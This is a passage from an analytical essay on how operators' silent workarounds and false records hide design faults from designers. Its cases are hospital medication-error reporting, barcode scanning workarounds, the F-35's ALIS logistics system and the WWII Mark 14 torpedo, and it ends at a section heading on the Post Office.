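In *What are incident reports telling us?* (2015), Westbrook, Li and colleagues counted medication errors at two Sydney teaching hospitals, including errors that did no harm. They audited 3,291 patient records and found 12,567 prescribing errors, of which 1.2 in every thousand had an incident report. They also watched nurses give 7,451 doses, of which 2,043 involved at least one error, and none of these led to a report. The hospital with more incident reports had the lower error rate, so comparing the two by their reports would have ranked them in the wrong order.

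Li, Badgery-Parker and colleagues repeated the exercise at two children's hospitals (*Paediatric medication incident reporting*, 2024). Staff reported 0.3% of all clinical prescribing errors, 1.1% of those that could have been serious, and four of the 40 (10%) that harmed a child. They reported errors more often when the outcome was worse, which fits the insulin mix-up that nobody reported because the patient was unharmed.

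The study also shows that staff often fail to report errors because they have not noticed them. Of the 2,224 potentially serious prescribing errors, staff detected 580, or 26%, and reported 25. Assuming those 25 were among the 580, staff reported about 4% of the errors they detected. An easier reporting form could raise that 4%, but it would not lead staff to report the 1,644 errors they did not detect.

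All of these studies measure r, not c. They start with harm or errors that reviewers could find and count how many led to a report. When a nurse notices that a pump is running too fast and resets it before it affects the patient, the event appears in neither count. Li and colleagues come closest to measuring compensation, because staff presumably corrected many of the errors they detected, but the study counted only detections. Prescribing errors are also people's mistakes, so even a count of corrections would not give the compensation rate for a machine's defect.

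The 4% matters to the assumption that nobody reports a problem they have corrected, because a rate of only 2% would bring A level with B. If operators reported corrections as often as these staff reported detected errors, and the reports reached the designer, A would return to the top of the list. But these reports went to the hospitals' own incident systems, and a software or equipment maker may never see them.

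The true values of r may be even lower than these studies suggest, because patient records do not contain every harmful event. Classen and colleagues note that researchers who watch care directly find more harm than those who read the records later. Estimates from record review are also highly sensitive to how far reviewers agree and how confident they are, according to *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported*, a Dutch study of incident reports, complaints and legal claims.

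The 50% reporting rate in the worked example now looks too high. At 14%, defect A would produce 1.4 reports in 10,000 uses and B about 2.5, and at 1%, A would produce one report in 100,000 uses. A lower rate does not change which defect is reported more often if it is the same for both, but the rates may well differ. *A qualitative, multi-framework methodology for analysing health information technology–related patient safety incidents* (2026) cautions that reports may over-represent events that people see as unusual or serious. Operators are unlikely to see A as either, because they clear it with a restart every day.

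### Estimating the events on neither list

The overlap between two incomplete sources can indicate how much both have missed. Ecologists use this method, called *capture-recapture*, to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, then catch a second batch and count how many are already marked.

Suppose a machine's log and a team of observers each record some of the occurrences of a defect, whether or not an operator corrects them. The log contains 60, the observers record 50, and 15 appear in both. (These numbers are also invented.) The log contains 15 of the observers' 50, or 30%. If it also contains 30% of all occurrences, the total is 60 ÷ 0.3 = 200. In general, the estimate is the two counts multiplied together and divided by the overlap, here 60 × 50 ÷ 15. Together the lists contain 95 different occurrences, so about 105 are on neither. Because the overlap is only 15,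 chance alone could put the true total between about 130 and 260.

If the 200 occurrences arose in 10,000 uses, p is 2%. Suppose the observers also noted that operators had corrected about 95% of them. That leaves about ten uncorrected failures. If the designer received five reports, r is about 50%. These are the values for defect A, and the designer could not have worked them out from the five reports alone.

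The method assumes that the two sources are independent, so that being in the log makes an occurrence neither more nor less likely to be on the observers' list. This often fails for machine faults, because a crash that freezes the screen is likely to be both logged and noticed by an observer. The overlap is then too large and the estimate too low. With 30 shared occurrences instead of 15, for example, the estimate would be 100. If the observers mostly worked where logging was poor, the overlap would be too small and the estimate too high, so that ten shared occurrences would give 300. Analysts also have to match entries correctly between the lists, which is harder when a workaround has put a false entry in the log. Logs can also have uneven gaps, as those of AI coding agents do.

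*Use of the Capture-Recapture Method*, a 2022 study of French databases, applied the technique to kidney injuries caused by drugs. The researchers' own review of a group of patients had identified 75% of the estimated cases, while the national database of spontaneous reports contained 6.1%. But two sources do not always overlap enough to give an estimate. In *Mix of methods is needed to identify adverse events in general practice*, Wetzels, Wolters and colleagues (2008) worked with five general practitioners to try five methods, including reports by doctors and pharmacists, a patient survey and record reviews. They found 68 events, each by only one method. With no overlap, the formula would require dividing by zero. There may have been a very large number of events, or each method may have been picking up a different kind.

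Silent compensation is a harder problem because some corrections may have no chance of appearing on either list. If operators made another 300 corrections that left no log entry and were too quick for an observer to notice, the two lists and their overlap would be the same, and the estimate would still be 200.

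## How workarounds write false entries into the record

The engineering analysts who entered hot pipes as cold ones got correct answers, but their saved files described pipes that did not exist. Nurses who use barcode scanners also sometimes create false entries. A correction that leaves no entry makes a fault look rarer than it is, though a second source can sometimes fill the gap. A false entry looks like a true one, so it gives nobody a reason to look for a second source. Operators may also stop trusting the official record and keep an accurate one of their own, which the designer does not see. Crews who maintain the F-35 fighter have kept private records because the official ones were so often wrong.

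### A barcode on the doorjamb

Many hospitals use barcodes to catch medication mistakes just before they reach the patient. A nurse collects the drugs, checks their labels against an electronic list of the patient's medicines, and scans each drug's barcode and then the patient's wristband. The computer compares both scans with the order and raises an alert if something does not match. The nurse can then correct the mistake or *override* the alert and carry on. Nurses can also override the scanning step when a barcode is missing or unreadable. They must give a reason for either kind of override. A central database stores every alert, override and recorded dose.

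In *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008) studied two widely used barcode systems at five US hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They used five methods because they expected each one to miss something. They watched nurses give drugs, interviewed staff, sat in on meetings about the system, and took part in one hospital's formal exercise to list everything that could go wrong. They also analysed a month of override logs from the other four hospitals. They found 15 kinds of workaround and 31 probable causes.

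Many of the causes were ordinary nuisances. Computer carts were too big for patients' rooms or had to stay plugged into a corridor socket. Batteries died. Patients chewed their wristbands, soaked them or took them off, and nurses did not want to wake a sleeping patient to scan one. Some drug barcodes would not scan because another label covered them, sometimes a reminder to scan the barcode.

One workaround was to copy the patient's barcode and put the copy somewhere more convenient. The researchers found copies on doorjambs, supply-room walls, clipboards and the scanners themselves. Some nurses carried copies on a belt ring or wore several patients' barcodes around a sleeve.

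Suppose a nurse's cart does not fit through the door of a patient's room. The nurse scans the drug in the corridor, then scans a copy of the patient's wristband barcode on the doorjamb. The patient, drug, dose and time all match the order in the computer, so it raises no alert, and the database records a correct identity check. The nurse then walks in and gives the drug to the person in the bed without scanning that person's wristband.

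If the dose goes to the right patient, the patient comes to no harm, and the record is false only in showing a bedside check that never took place. But if two patients have swapped beds, the database will show a correct dose for someone who did not receive it and nothing for the person who did. The wristband scan, which hospitals use to prevent this mistake, would help conceal it.

An override leaves much better evidence. If the wristband is unreadable and the nurse overrides the scan, the database records that the dose went ahead without a confirmed identity and includes the nurse's explanation. The hospital can count these cases and investigate what is wrong with its wristbands.

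Several other workarounds that Koppel and colleagues describe also produce records that look normal:

| What the nurse does | What the record shows | What may be untrue |
|---|---|---|
| Scans a copy of the patient's barcode on the doorjamb | The right patient | Nobody checked who was in the bed |
| Scans one packet four times for a four-tablet dose | Four matching tablets | The other three may be a different drug or strength |
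| Documents a dose before the patient takes it | A dose given | The patient may never swallow it |
| Gives 4 mg from a 10 mg syringe of morphine and leaves the automatic entry as it is | 10 mg given | The patient received 4 mg |
| Overrides the scan | A dose without a confirming scan, and a reason | The reason may be wrong or vague |

In the morphine example, the nurse gives the dose the doctor ordered. The pharmacy has supplied a larger syringe, and recording the smaller amount takes extra steps. A doctor who later used the record to decide the next dose would start from a figure two and a half times too high.

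### What the override log could show

Koppel and colleagues analysed logs from December 2005. Nurses overrode the drug check for 31,772 of 307,698 medications, or 10.3%. They overrode the patient check on 4.2% of the 142,203 occasions when a patient received one or more drugs. The paper's abstract describes this as 4.2% of patients, but a patient who received drugs several times a day would count each time.

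These entries contain useful information about the equipment. Missing or unreadable wristbands accounted for 3,631 of roughly 6,000 patient overrides, and equipment failures such as flat batteries and broken scanners accounted for another 1,334. One hospital group eventually replaced the batteries in all its machines.

The drug overrides are less informative. In 24,620 of them, or about three-quarters, the nurse reported only that the barcode would not scan. The fault could have been in the label, the scanner or the software. An engineer could tell from these entries that scanning often failed, but would have to visit a ward to find out why.

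The copies on the doorjambs did not show up in the logs. The researchers learned of them through all four of their other methods. They list the logs as a source for only three of the 15 workarounds: skipping the patient scan, skipping the drug scan, and recording a full dose after giving a partial one. Someone who studied the system only through its database could have missed the other 12.

False entries also make it hard to judge whether a hospital is improving. Suppose nurses override 42 of every 1,000 patient checks, about the rate in these logs. If the hospital buys tougher wristbands and half of the overrides become proper scans, the rate falls to 21. If nurses instead start scanning copies of the wristbands in half of these cases, the rate also falls to 21, but no more patients have had their identity checked. A manager who reprimands nurses for overriding may well cause the second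 result. Koppel and colleagues recommend coaching staff rather than punishing them, and making the policy easier to follow than to work around.

The same problem affects the evidence that the scanners work. Over a later year, the four hospitals logged 23,828 alerts that apparently led a nurse to change the drug or the patient. That is nearly four for every 1,000 drugs given or patients identified, and it is good evidence that the system prevents mistakes. When a nurse scans a barcode on the doorjamb, the computer still checks the drug, but it cannot warn that the wrong patient is in the bed. These wrong-patient mistakes are therefore missing from the alert count, and a hospital might take their absence as a sign of safety.

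Koppel and colleagues did not measure how often nurses used each workaround or whether any patient was harmed. The nurses knew that someone was watching, so they probably followed the rules more closely than usual.

According to Koppel and colleagues, the workarounds were "neither rare nor secret": staff reported them often, hospital committees discussed them, and vendors knew of many. The vendors changed their hardware and software in response to some of the findings. But they could not tell from the database how many scans were of copies, or whether a new version had reduced the number.

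### Jets that were fit to fly, except on the computer

In hospitals, the false entries made care look more orderly than it was. The F-35's records, by contrast, often showed a problem with a jet that was ready to fly.

Crews maintain the F-35 using the Autonomic Logistics Information System, or ALIS, which the jet's maker, Lockheed Martin, also developed. Its more than 65 applications handle maintenance, spare parts, mission planning and training. Certain parts have an electronic record that includes the part's remaining service life. Under F-35 policy, a jet is ready to fly only when ALIS contains the record for every such part installed on it.

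For *Weapon System Sustainment* (2020), auditors from GAO, which works for the US Congress, visited five American bases and heard from more than 160 users. Users at all five bases said that part records were frequently wrong, corrupt or missing. When a record was bad, ALIS signalled that the jet should stay on the ground, often when maintainers knew that the parts were safe and correctly installed. Over six months of 2019, users at one base encountered between 0 and 400 such problems a week.

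A Pentagon inspector general's audit cited by GAO found that 213 of 263 spare parts (81%) delivered to one base in June 2018 arrived without their electronic records.

Squadron leaders could accept the risk and let the jet fly anyway. At the base that reported up to 400 problems a week, they commonly did so when an aircraft had more than 20 faulty or missing records. Practice varied between bases and between types of part. One commander generally made crews fix the data first, but said that in wartime the squadron would fly without the corrections.

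These decisions were probably reasonable in most cases, since the maintainers had seen the parts. But users worried about how the habit might affect them. If nearly all alerts come from bad data, a crew that has learned to ignore them may also ignore one caused by a worn-out part, because the crew couldn't distinguish the two from the alert itself.

### The spreadsheets

Crews still needed accurate information, so users at all five bases tracked data outside ALIS that the system should have captured automatically, such as aircraft performance and inspection deadlines. They did this voluntarily because they did not always trust the data in ALIS. Users at one base estimated that this tracking took 5,000 to 10,000 hours a year, roughly the work of two and a half to five full-time people.

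The hours cost wages and also took maintainers away from the aircraft. Manual tracking also created a new risk. Users at one base, who kept key aircraft data in Excel spreadsheets, feared they would overlook something critical.

The move to spreadsheets also limited what the designer could learn. Data that crews enter in ALIS pass through a central computer that Lockheed Martin owns, but data in a squadron's private spreadsheet do not. To find out how wrong the ALIS records were, an engineer would have to compare them with the spreadsheets at each base. Squadrons with better spreadsheets also depended less on accurate ALIS records for their daily work.

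Crews replaced whole applications in the same way. Users at all five bases avoided using the ALIS training tracker for its intended purpose, and at four they went back to older systems. In 2018, one Air Force command formally allowed some squadrons to do this because the application made routine work too burdensome. Unlike most workarounds, this one left a written record of the problem.

### Software faults counted as missing parts

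When an ALIS problem grounded a jet, the fleet's own statistics also recorded a false cause, either supply or maintenance. GAO concluded that this masked the effect of ALIS on the fleet's readiness.

If a part is on the jet but its electronic record is missing, the aircraft cannot officially fly until someone supplies the record. In the statistics, this can look like a supply problem. A programme manager who saw many such cases might reasonably decide to buy more parts, which would not fix the software and could bring in more parts without records.

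GAO relied on data about groundings attributed to supply problems when it reported in 2019 that poor aircraft performance was due largely to a shortage of spare parts. There is no reason to doubt the shortage, but ALIS failures may have caused some of those groundings, and the categories gave no way to separate these from the rest.

Only two bases had begun to track the effect of ALIS separately. One calculated that ALIS had grounded its jets for 16,221 hours in a year, or 2% of possible flight hours. The other calculated 3,246 hours, or 0.5%. At a third base, jets spent 9,262 hours, or 9% of possible flight hours, on the ground while requests for help with ALIS went unresolved, mainly because of faulty part records. The bases counted hours in different ways and over different periods, so the figures are a poor basis for a fleet-wide estimate.

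The bases' totals of hours lost to ALIS also leave out the workarounds. If a crew spent a day getting past an ALIS fault and the jet flew, or if a commander ignored the signal to ground it, the base's total did not change. A squadron that got better at coping would therefore have reported fewer lost hours, even if the software had stayed the same.

### Known faults of unknown size

ALIS users complained about the system to auditors for reports in 2014, 2016 and 2020. One Air Force base had 20 full-time "ALIS expeditors", who tracked the system's problems and helped ensure that aircraft were safe to fly. By September 2019, Lockheed Martin's own list contained about 4,700 open deficiencies in ALIS, about a third of which dated from 2017 or earlier.

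The reporting process made complaints less useful. Crews sent each problem to the contractor as an "action request" and could wait months for an answer. They could not search other squadrons' requests for a solution, so 20 squadrons with the same fault might each have to report it or work around it. The Pentagon paid a fee for every request.

The system for ranking deficiencies also took account of workarounds. The two most serious categories covered faults that could jeopardise safety or security, or hinder a mission. Category 3 covered faults that harmed an essential capability but had a known workaround. This is a sensible way to decide what to fix first if somebody knows how much time the workarounds take, but nobody was counting those hours across the fleet.

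The Pentagon also had not decided how well ALIS should work. In September 2014, GAO recommended that it set up a process for measuring performance, with targets based on users' needs. The Pentagon agreed, but five years and more than 400 aircraft later, it was still developing the measures and had no date for finishing them. Meanwhile, testers mostly checked whether each version of ALIS was better than the last, for example by timing how long a screen took to load.

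By that test, ALIS was improving, since users at all five bases said it was faster than it had been five years earlier. But a faster system can still display false records, and without a target the Pentagon could not say how many were too many. It also could not tell how much of the squadrons' ability to fly came from the system and how much came from the people working around it.

The operators had done much of what second-order problem solving requires by telling people who could have removed the cause. The designers and the Pentagon therefore knew roughly what was wrong. But the workarounds and misleading categories hid the size of the problem, which a programme office needs to know when weighing better logistics software against more aircraft or spare parts. Officials acknowledged that they had long given the aircraft priority over its logistics system. We cannot tell whether an accurate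 figure would have changed their minds.

### From ALIS to ODIN

On 21 January 2020 the Pentagon announced that it would replace ALIS with a cloud-based system, the Operational Data Integrated Network (ODIN), as Host (2020) reported in *Pentagon announces replacement for F-35's ALIS*. ODIN was meant to substantially reduce the workload of maintainers and administrators.

The ODIN hardware came before the new software. *Team Edwards helps pave way for new F-35 ODIN hardware* (F-35 Joint Program Office, 2020) reports that a Marine squadron in Arizona flew with the support of ODIN computers in September 2020, but the computers were running the then-current version of ALIS. By January 2022 the office had delivered the first 14 sets of hardware, on schedule and within budget. The programme had also expected to begin delivering the new software in 2022, but Inside Defense (2022) reported that the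 work had slowed and that a new schedule was still being prepared.

By August 2021, some users had become less eager for a replacement. Breaking Defense (2021) quoted the programme's head, Lieutenant General Eric Fick, as saying that users were starting to like the upgraded ALIS a little more and did not want the move to ODIN to spoil it. Their view may simply have been fair, since ALIS had improved in some respects. Crews had also spent years learning their own ways of operating it, and a new system would make some of that knowledge useless.

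In February 2024 DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, found that ODIN hardware was reaching squadrons across the fleet but still running ALIS software. The transition was still under way in February 2026, when Lockheed Martin received a $47.6 million order that included moving from ALIS to ODIN, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin to handle logistics and mission planning software for F-35 jet* (2026). That June the programme's new head, Lieutenant General Gregory Masiello, told senators that it was important to get the "logistics IT in place", as the transcript of the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive an Update on the F-35 Aircraft Program* (2026) shows.

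The test office also found a closer example of silent compensation than the spreadsheets. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Pentagon Report* (2025) describes instabilities that can require pilots to reset the jet's mission systems in flight, which could have severe consequences in combat. ALIS could not log these resets automatically, and pilots typically did not enter them by hand. The testers knew that resets happened, but they could not tell from the maintenance records how often, on which jets, or whether a software update had made them rarer.

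Meanwhile, the share of time in which US F-35s could fly and perform at least one of their missions fell from 67% in fiscal year 2021 to 44% in 2025, according to GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026). The programme office blamed too few spare parts, inefficient maintenance, limited repair capacity, the number of different aircraft configurations, rigid programme rules and corrosion, but did not list ALIS or ODIN as a cause.

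The list may be right. A jet without a canopy cannot fly however good its records are, and the programme had bought far too few parts for a fleet that nearly doubled in those years. But the records were still in dispute. In June 2026 Masiello told the senators that a physical inventory had left the programme confident that it could track its parts. In November *Pentagon can’t track millions of F-35 spare parts, watchdog finds* (Peck, 2026) reported GAO's finding that the department "struggles to account" for them. If the fleet's statistics still count a missing electronic record as a supply problem, some of the shortage that the programme now plans to spend billions on will come from missing records rather than a lack of parts.

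## How designers come to blame the operator

If most people who use a machine seem to manage but a few keep reporting trouble, its designer may conclude that the few are doing something wrong. Suppose 100 crews have the same weapon and ten complain that it fails. The designer would expect nearly every crew to complain about a faulty weapon, and so infers that the ten crews are at fault. This reasoning is sound if the other 90 use the weapon as instructed and would report a failure. But if the 90 have found a way to correct for a fault and haven't reported it, only ten crews will complain even though the weapon is faulty.

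The ten crews that complain may be the ones that follow the instructions most closely. If their superiors punish them, other crews have a good reason to correct the fault without reporting it, and the next crew to complain will look even more unusual.

Organisations also blame operators to protect themselves. An organisation that already has good evidence of a fault cannot claim that operators' workarounds kept it from knowing. Both workarounds and self-protection played a part when the US Navy blamed operators for failures of its main submarine torpedo in the Second World War.

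### Three faults in one torpedo

American submarines entered the war in December 1941 with the Mark 14, a steam-driven torpedo that cost about $10,000 and could run 4,500 yards at 46 knots. The Navy's Bureau of Ordnance was responsible for the torpedo, and its station at Newport, Rhode Island, had designed and tested it. The torpedo could explode when it struck a ship's side. It also carried a secret device, the Mark 6 exploder, that was supposed to detect a ship's magnetic field and set off the warhead beneath the keel, where the ship had no armour.

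The Mark 14 torpedo ran about ten feet deeper than its crew had set it. Frederick Milford explains why in a history for the Naval Submarine League. The depth mechanism measured water pressure at the torpedo's tapering tail. Water flowing past the tail lowered the pressure there, so the mechanism steered the torpedo down as if it were too shallow. The torpedo station at Newport checked the depth with a recorder in the test head, but the flow lowered the pressure at the recorder by almost the same amount. The two readings matched, and the station took this as proof that the depth was right. Checking the recorder in a tank of still water could not reveal the error, which appeared only when the torpedo was moving. Live torpedoes also ran deeper because their warheads were heavier than the practice heads Newport used.

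The magnetic exploder responded to changes in the horizontal part of the magnetic field around a ship. At Newport's latitude, the sharpest change came close to the keel. Nearer the equator, the ship's field spread out differently, and the exploder could go off 50 feet short of the target or fail to go off at all.

The contact exploder had a firing pin that moved at right angles to the torpedo's path. In a head-on hit at full speed, the impact jammed the pin or bent its guides. A glancing hit was gentler, and the exploder usually worked. The same mechanism had been reliable in a torpedo that ran at 33.5 knots, but the forces in a head-on hit at 46 knots were almost twice as great.

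Each fault hid the next. A torpedo that passed far below a ship could not strike the hull and was often too deep for the magnetic exploder to respond, so the faults in the contact and magnetic exploders rarely showed. Once crews allowed for the depth error, more torpedoes exploded early. Once the fleet switched off the magnetic exploder, more torpedoes reached the hull, and captains heard them hit without exploding. Sometimes two faults cancelled out. A torpedo aimed at a ship's side ran underneath, and the magnetic exploder set it off there, so it counted as a hit.

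| Fault | Evidence from the fleet | Official response | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs too deep | Net tests, June 1942 | Bureau confirms a ten-foot error, 1 August 1942 | Crews subtract ten feet; modification kits from late 1942 |
| Magnetic exploder fires early or not at all | Captains' reports from the first months of the war | Pacific Fleet orders it off, 24 June 1943 | Southwest Pacific submarines follow between December 1943 and spring 1944 |
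| Contact exploder jams | *Tinosa*'s attack, July 1943; cliff and drop tests, August 1943 | Bureau endorses the fleet's lighter pin and adds a stronger spring | First modified torpedoes sail, 30 September 1943 |

Sources disagree on several of these dates. ibiblio's *Torpedoes*, a chapter from the Bureau's official history of the war, dates the order to switch off the magnetic exploder to 24 July 1943. Milford gives 24 June, as does Cox (2017), the director of the Navy's history office, in *Torpedo Versus Torpedo*. June seems more likely, since most other accounts also give it. Milford says the Southwest Pacific command stopped using the device in December 1943, while Invention & Technology's *Hit Or Miss* says March 1944.

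### Ten feet too deep

Captains suspected the torpedoes almost at once. In December 1941 the submarine *Sargo* fired 12 or 13 of them, depending on the account, and hit nothing. The following month the Bureau sent an expert to Pearl Harbor. Matthews (2011), in *Mark XIV Torpedo Case Study*, quotes a submarine staff officer who watched the inspection. The officer noticed that the expert had turned a torpedo's gyroscope backwards, which could have sent it off course. He recalled that the expert found nothing wrong with the crews' procedures but still blamed the crews in his report. This account comes from the side the expert blamed, so it may be a little unfair to him.

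Newport's own tests in October 1941 had already suggested that the Mark 14 ran four feet too deep, but nobody told the submarine commands. After new tests gave the same figure, the Bureau informed the Pacific submarine commander on 30 March 1942 and the rest of the submarine force a month later.

In June, Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who had just taken over the submarines in Australia, had the *Skipjack* fire three torpedoes through a fishing net. Two set to run at 10 feet went through it at 25 and 18 feet, and the third, set at zero, went through at 11. On average, they ran a little over 11 feet too deep. Pacific submarines had fired more than 800 torpedoes by then. When the Bureau objected to the method, Lockwood repeated the test and got the same result. The Navy's chief, Admiral Ernest King, then made the Bureau investigate.

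Edward Beach, who served aboard the *Trigger*, wrote the memoir *Culpable Negligence* (American Heritage, 2025) nearly forty years after his patrols. He recalls that the more successful captains had long been setting their torpedoes to run at three feet against large ships and zero against small ones. *Trigger*'s crew always tried to fire from 1,500 yards with a setting of six feet, because that seemed to work. Officers exchanged these settings over drinks between patrols but left them out of their patrol reports, because the settings broke specific orders and would have brought censure.

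Suppose two captains attack similar ships that extend 15 feet below the surface. One sets the torpedo at ten feet, as ordered, and it passes underneath at 20. The other secretly sets it at three, and it hits the hull at 13. In the Bureau's evidence, both captains used the same weapon in the same way, so the first looks like a bad shot.

### Two per cent or ten per cent

A torpedo that exploded too early looked much like a hit when seen through a periscope. In April 1943 the submarine *Tunny* slipped between the columns of a Japanese convoy and fired ten torpedoes at its aircraft carriers from less than 900 yards. The crew heard seven explosions, but all seven torpedoes had gone off before they reached their targets, and the carriers suffered only minor damage.

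Captains were convinced that about 10% of their torpedoes exploded early. The Bureau, which analysed combat reports as they came in, put the figure at no more than 2%. According to the official history, nobody could determine the exact figure. But the combat reports almost certainly understated it, because captains naturally recorded some early explosions as hits.

Captains also tampered with the exploder. According to NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, many put to sea with the magnetic device active, as ordered, and disabled it once they were out of sight of land. Cox writes that nearly all the captains who suspected the device asked for permission to turn it off, and that their superiors refused. Some turned it off anyway. A torpedo that had to strike the hull was less likely to sink a ship by itself, and torpedoes were scarce, so these captains exaggerated the size of their targets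 to justify firing more torpedoes. *Sargo*'s captain had disabled the device on the first patrol of the war and got into considerable trouble for it.

Suppose the fleet fired 1,000 torpedoes, all recorded as using the magnetic exploder, and that the exploder went off early 10% of the time when it was on. If captains had secretly disabled it in 400 of them, only the other 600 could go off early, and about 60 would. If captains mistook half of those for hits, their reports would contain 30 early explosions, or 3%. The 400 and the half are invented, since nobody recorded how many exploders captains disabled. But with numbers like these, a fault as common as the captains believed could produce a figure close to the Bureau's even if the Bureau counted correctly.

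The secrecy also deprived the Bureau of a useful experiment. Some captains were firing the torpedo with the magnetic device on and others with it off, against the same kinds of ship in the same waters. Comparing their results might have settled the argument a year earlier. But to report that the torpedo worked better with the device off, a captain would have had to admit turning it off.

Many captains were already disabling the Mark 14 torpedo's magnetic exploder when Admiral Chester Nimitz finally ordered the Pacific Fleet to do so, according to Defense Media Network's *The Mark 14 Torpedo Scandal*. In the Southwest Pacific, Rear Admiral Ralph Christie, who had worked on the exploder's development, held out for months longer. He feared that if every command gave it up, the Navy would abandon the idea for the rest of the war. On the day he gave in, he wrote "We are licked" in his diary, which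 is quoted in an article for the Naval Submarine League.

### Nine failures in 1,800 shots

Around mid-1943, the submarine command at Pearl Harbor reported that its boats had fired more than 1,800 torpedoes and scored over 600 hits. It listed nine contact exploder failures. By those figures, the exploder had failed in about 1.5% of the torpedoes that reached a ship. The fleet sent this report to the Bureau, so the reassuring number came from the operators themselves.

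On 24 July the *Tinosa* stopped one of Japan's largest tankers with torpedoes fired from a poor angle at long range. Lieutenant Commander Lawrence Daspit then moved to an ideal position 875 yards away and fired nine more at the motionless ship. None exploded. Daspit took his last torpedo back to Pearl Harbor, where inspectors found nothing wrong with it. At the end of August Lockwood had torpedoes fired at an underwater cliff in Hawaii, and the third was a dud. His officers then dropped concrete-filled warheads from a crane onto a steel plate. Seven out of ten exploders failed when the plate was square to the fall, but every one worked when the officers tilted the plate to imitate a glancing blow.

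The drop tests reproduced only the worst kind of impact, so we should not expect 70% of real hits to have been duds. Many of the 600 hits must have been oblique, and others may have been magnetic explosions. Still, a fault this severe should have shown up more than nine times. Two likely reasons it didn't are that captains who saw no explosion usually had no proof of a hit, and that they expected nobody to believe them. The joke in Pacific wardrooms was that the Bureau defined a dud as "a skipper's alibi to explain his miss".

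The wide variation in hit rates gave the Bureau another reason to suspect the captains. Some reported hits with more than 60% of their torpedoes, while others with the same equipment in the same theatre reported fewer than 10%. If the torpedoes were all the same, the difference had to come from the captains. But by this time one captain might have disabled the magnetic exploder while another had obeyed orders and left it on. A captain who liked to attack at a right angle would also have had more duds than one who fired from whatever angle was convenient.

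We cannot tell how much of the gap came from such differences. Some captains were better than others, and the Navy relieved several for lack of aggression, in some cases with good reason. About 40% of attacks took place at periscope depth between seven in the evening and six in the morning, when it was hard to judge a target's course or see what a torpedo had done. Captains also overestimated how many ships they sank. Pacific submarines fired 1,442 torpedoes in 1942 and claimed 211 ships, but Japanese records examined after the war supported only 109. The claims implied one sinking for every seven torpedoes, when the true figure was about one in 13. For the same reason, we should be somewhat cautious about the official history's statement that the Mark 14 was outperforming British and German torpedoes.

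Beach describes another fault, which the Navy never fully cured. A torpedo with a jammed rudder could run in a circle and come back at the submarine that had fired it. Nearly every boat experienced this at least once, and crews learned to dive out of the way. *Trigger* had to do so three times. A crew that failed to dive in time was unlikely to file a report. The Navy knows about the loss of the *Tang* and the *Tullibee* to their own torpedoes only because a few of their men survived Japanese prison camps. (*Tang*'s was a newer model, and nobody knows which type sank *Tullibee*.)

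### What the Bureau could have known anyway

Secret settings, disabled exploders and inflated claims help explain why the Bureau's wartime statistics looked good, but not how the torpedo entered service with its flaws, because nobody was compensating for them before the war.

In May 1926, Newport tested the magnetic exploder against a real target, an old submarine, and sank it. According to the official history, the first shot sank it, but Matthews and the Naval Submarine League article describe two shots, one of which failed. The Navy did not repeat the test before the war, and it kept the exploder so secret that most of the fleet did not know it existed until 1941. Practice torpedoes always ran under their targets to avoid damage, so crews could not find out how deep the torpedoes ran or whether the contact exploder worked.

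Some operators did report the depth problem, with strong physical evidence. In 1938, half the torpedoes a destroyer command fired off California malfunctioned, and many came up with mud on their heads from a seabed 90 feet down. The Bureau sent an officer, who paid more attention to signs of poor maintenance than to the mud. A year later, Newport itself reported unexplained early explosions. A visiting physicist found four causes and told the Bureau that the station's engineers were not testing the exploder properly. The Bureau ordered corrections, but they were inadequate.

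The depth test needed only a fishing net, and the Bureau could have run one as soon as the first complaints arrived. Milford attributes the delay largely to isolation. From 1923 Newport had a monopoly on American torpedoes, little contact with outside engineers and a high opinion of its own expertise. The official history attributes the delay to misplaced confidence and denies that the Bureau was covering up old mistakes. Both explanations are compatible with ordinary self-protection, in which people demand stronger evidence against their own work than for it. The Bureau's chief, Rear Admiral William Blandy, later wrote to Newport that failing to question a design that had not been realistically tested discredited both organisations. He ordered that the Navy never again adopt a torpedo device without testing it in conditions close to battle.

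*Damn the torpedoes*, an academic history of the affair, goes too far in arguing that the Navy's denial was inevitable, since Lockwood was also an admiral and believed his captains within weeks. But the Bureau's behaviour was not unique. The German navy's torpedoes had much the same three faults, and its shore establishment responded in many of the same ways. Submariners also had pride to protect. Milford quotes one who claimed half a century later that the operating forces had solved all three problems without any help from Newport or Washington. In fact the Bureau ran its own tests on the contact exploder in Chesapeake Bay, found the same cause and combined its stronger spring with the fleet's lighter pin.

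The Bureau's defensiveness also made its data worse. Captains hid their corrections because the Navy had forbidden such changes and blamed people who complained. A designer who read the patrol reports in good faith in 1943 could still be misled, partly because of how the Navy had treated captains in 1942.

### "Pilot error" in the cockpit

Wartime pilots sometimes raised the landing gear when they meant to move the flaps. In many cockpits the two controls looked alike and sat close together. Most pilots chose the right one nearly every time, so a pilot who crashed after choosing the wrong one seemed careless. The psychologist Alphonse Chapanis suspected that the design of the controls was at fault. Manufacturers could not easily move them apart on existing aircraft, so he gave them different shapes that pilots could recognise by touch, as UX Magazine's *Pilot error chapanis and the shape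 of things to come* describes.

In 1947, Paul Fitts and Richard Jones, working at an Air Force laboratory in Ohio, studied 460 errors that people had made in operating aircraft controls, according to The Mobility Forum's *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer* (2022). In about half, someone had confused one control with another. A companion report, *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (1947), covered 270 errors in reading instruments. Its stated purpose was to find ways of designing instruments that would make pilots more efficient and reduce accidents. Its full title puts "pilot error" in quotation marks, which suggests doubt about the term.

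Fitts and Jones found a way around the problem that the Bureau of Ordnance had failed to solve. Accident files contain the cases where a pilot pulled the wrong lever and could not recover. Fitts and Jones asked people, in interviews and in writing, to describe an error in detail whether or not it had ended in an accident, so they also learned of mistakes that pilots had corrected in time. If hundreds of competent pilots have reached for the same wrong lever, the one who crashed no longer looks like an exception.

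We can't tell from the accounts how often each error occurred, because people remember frightening mistakes better than dull ones and nobody counted the flights on which nothing went wrong. A pilot who pulls a badly placed lever by mistake may also still be at fault. But Fitts and Jones did show that the errors fell into a few kinds that designers could address. *Fitts and Jones' Analysis of Pilot Error* (1989) later applied their categories to cars and computers. The categories for control errors fit well, but those for misreading instruments fit less well.

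Nobody in this case seems to have been defending a design. The Air Force was studying its own cockpits, and pilots could describe a mistake without accusing anyone, which may be why so many described theirs.

### Shortfalls at the Post Office

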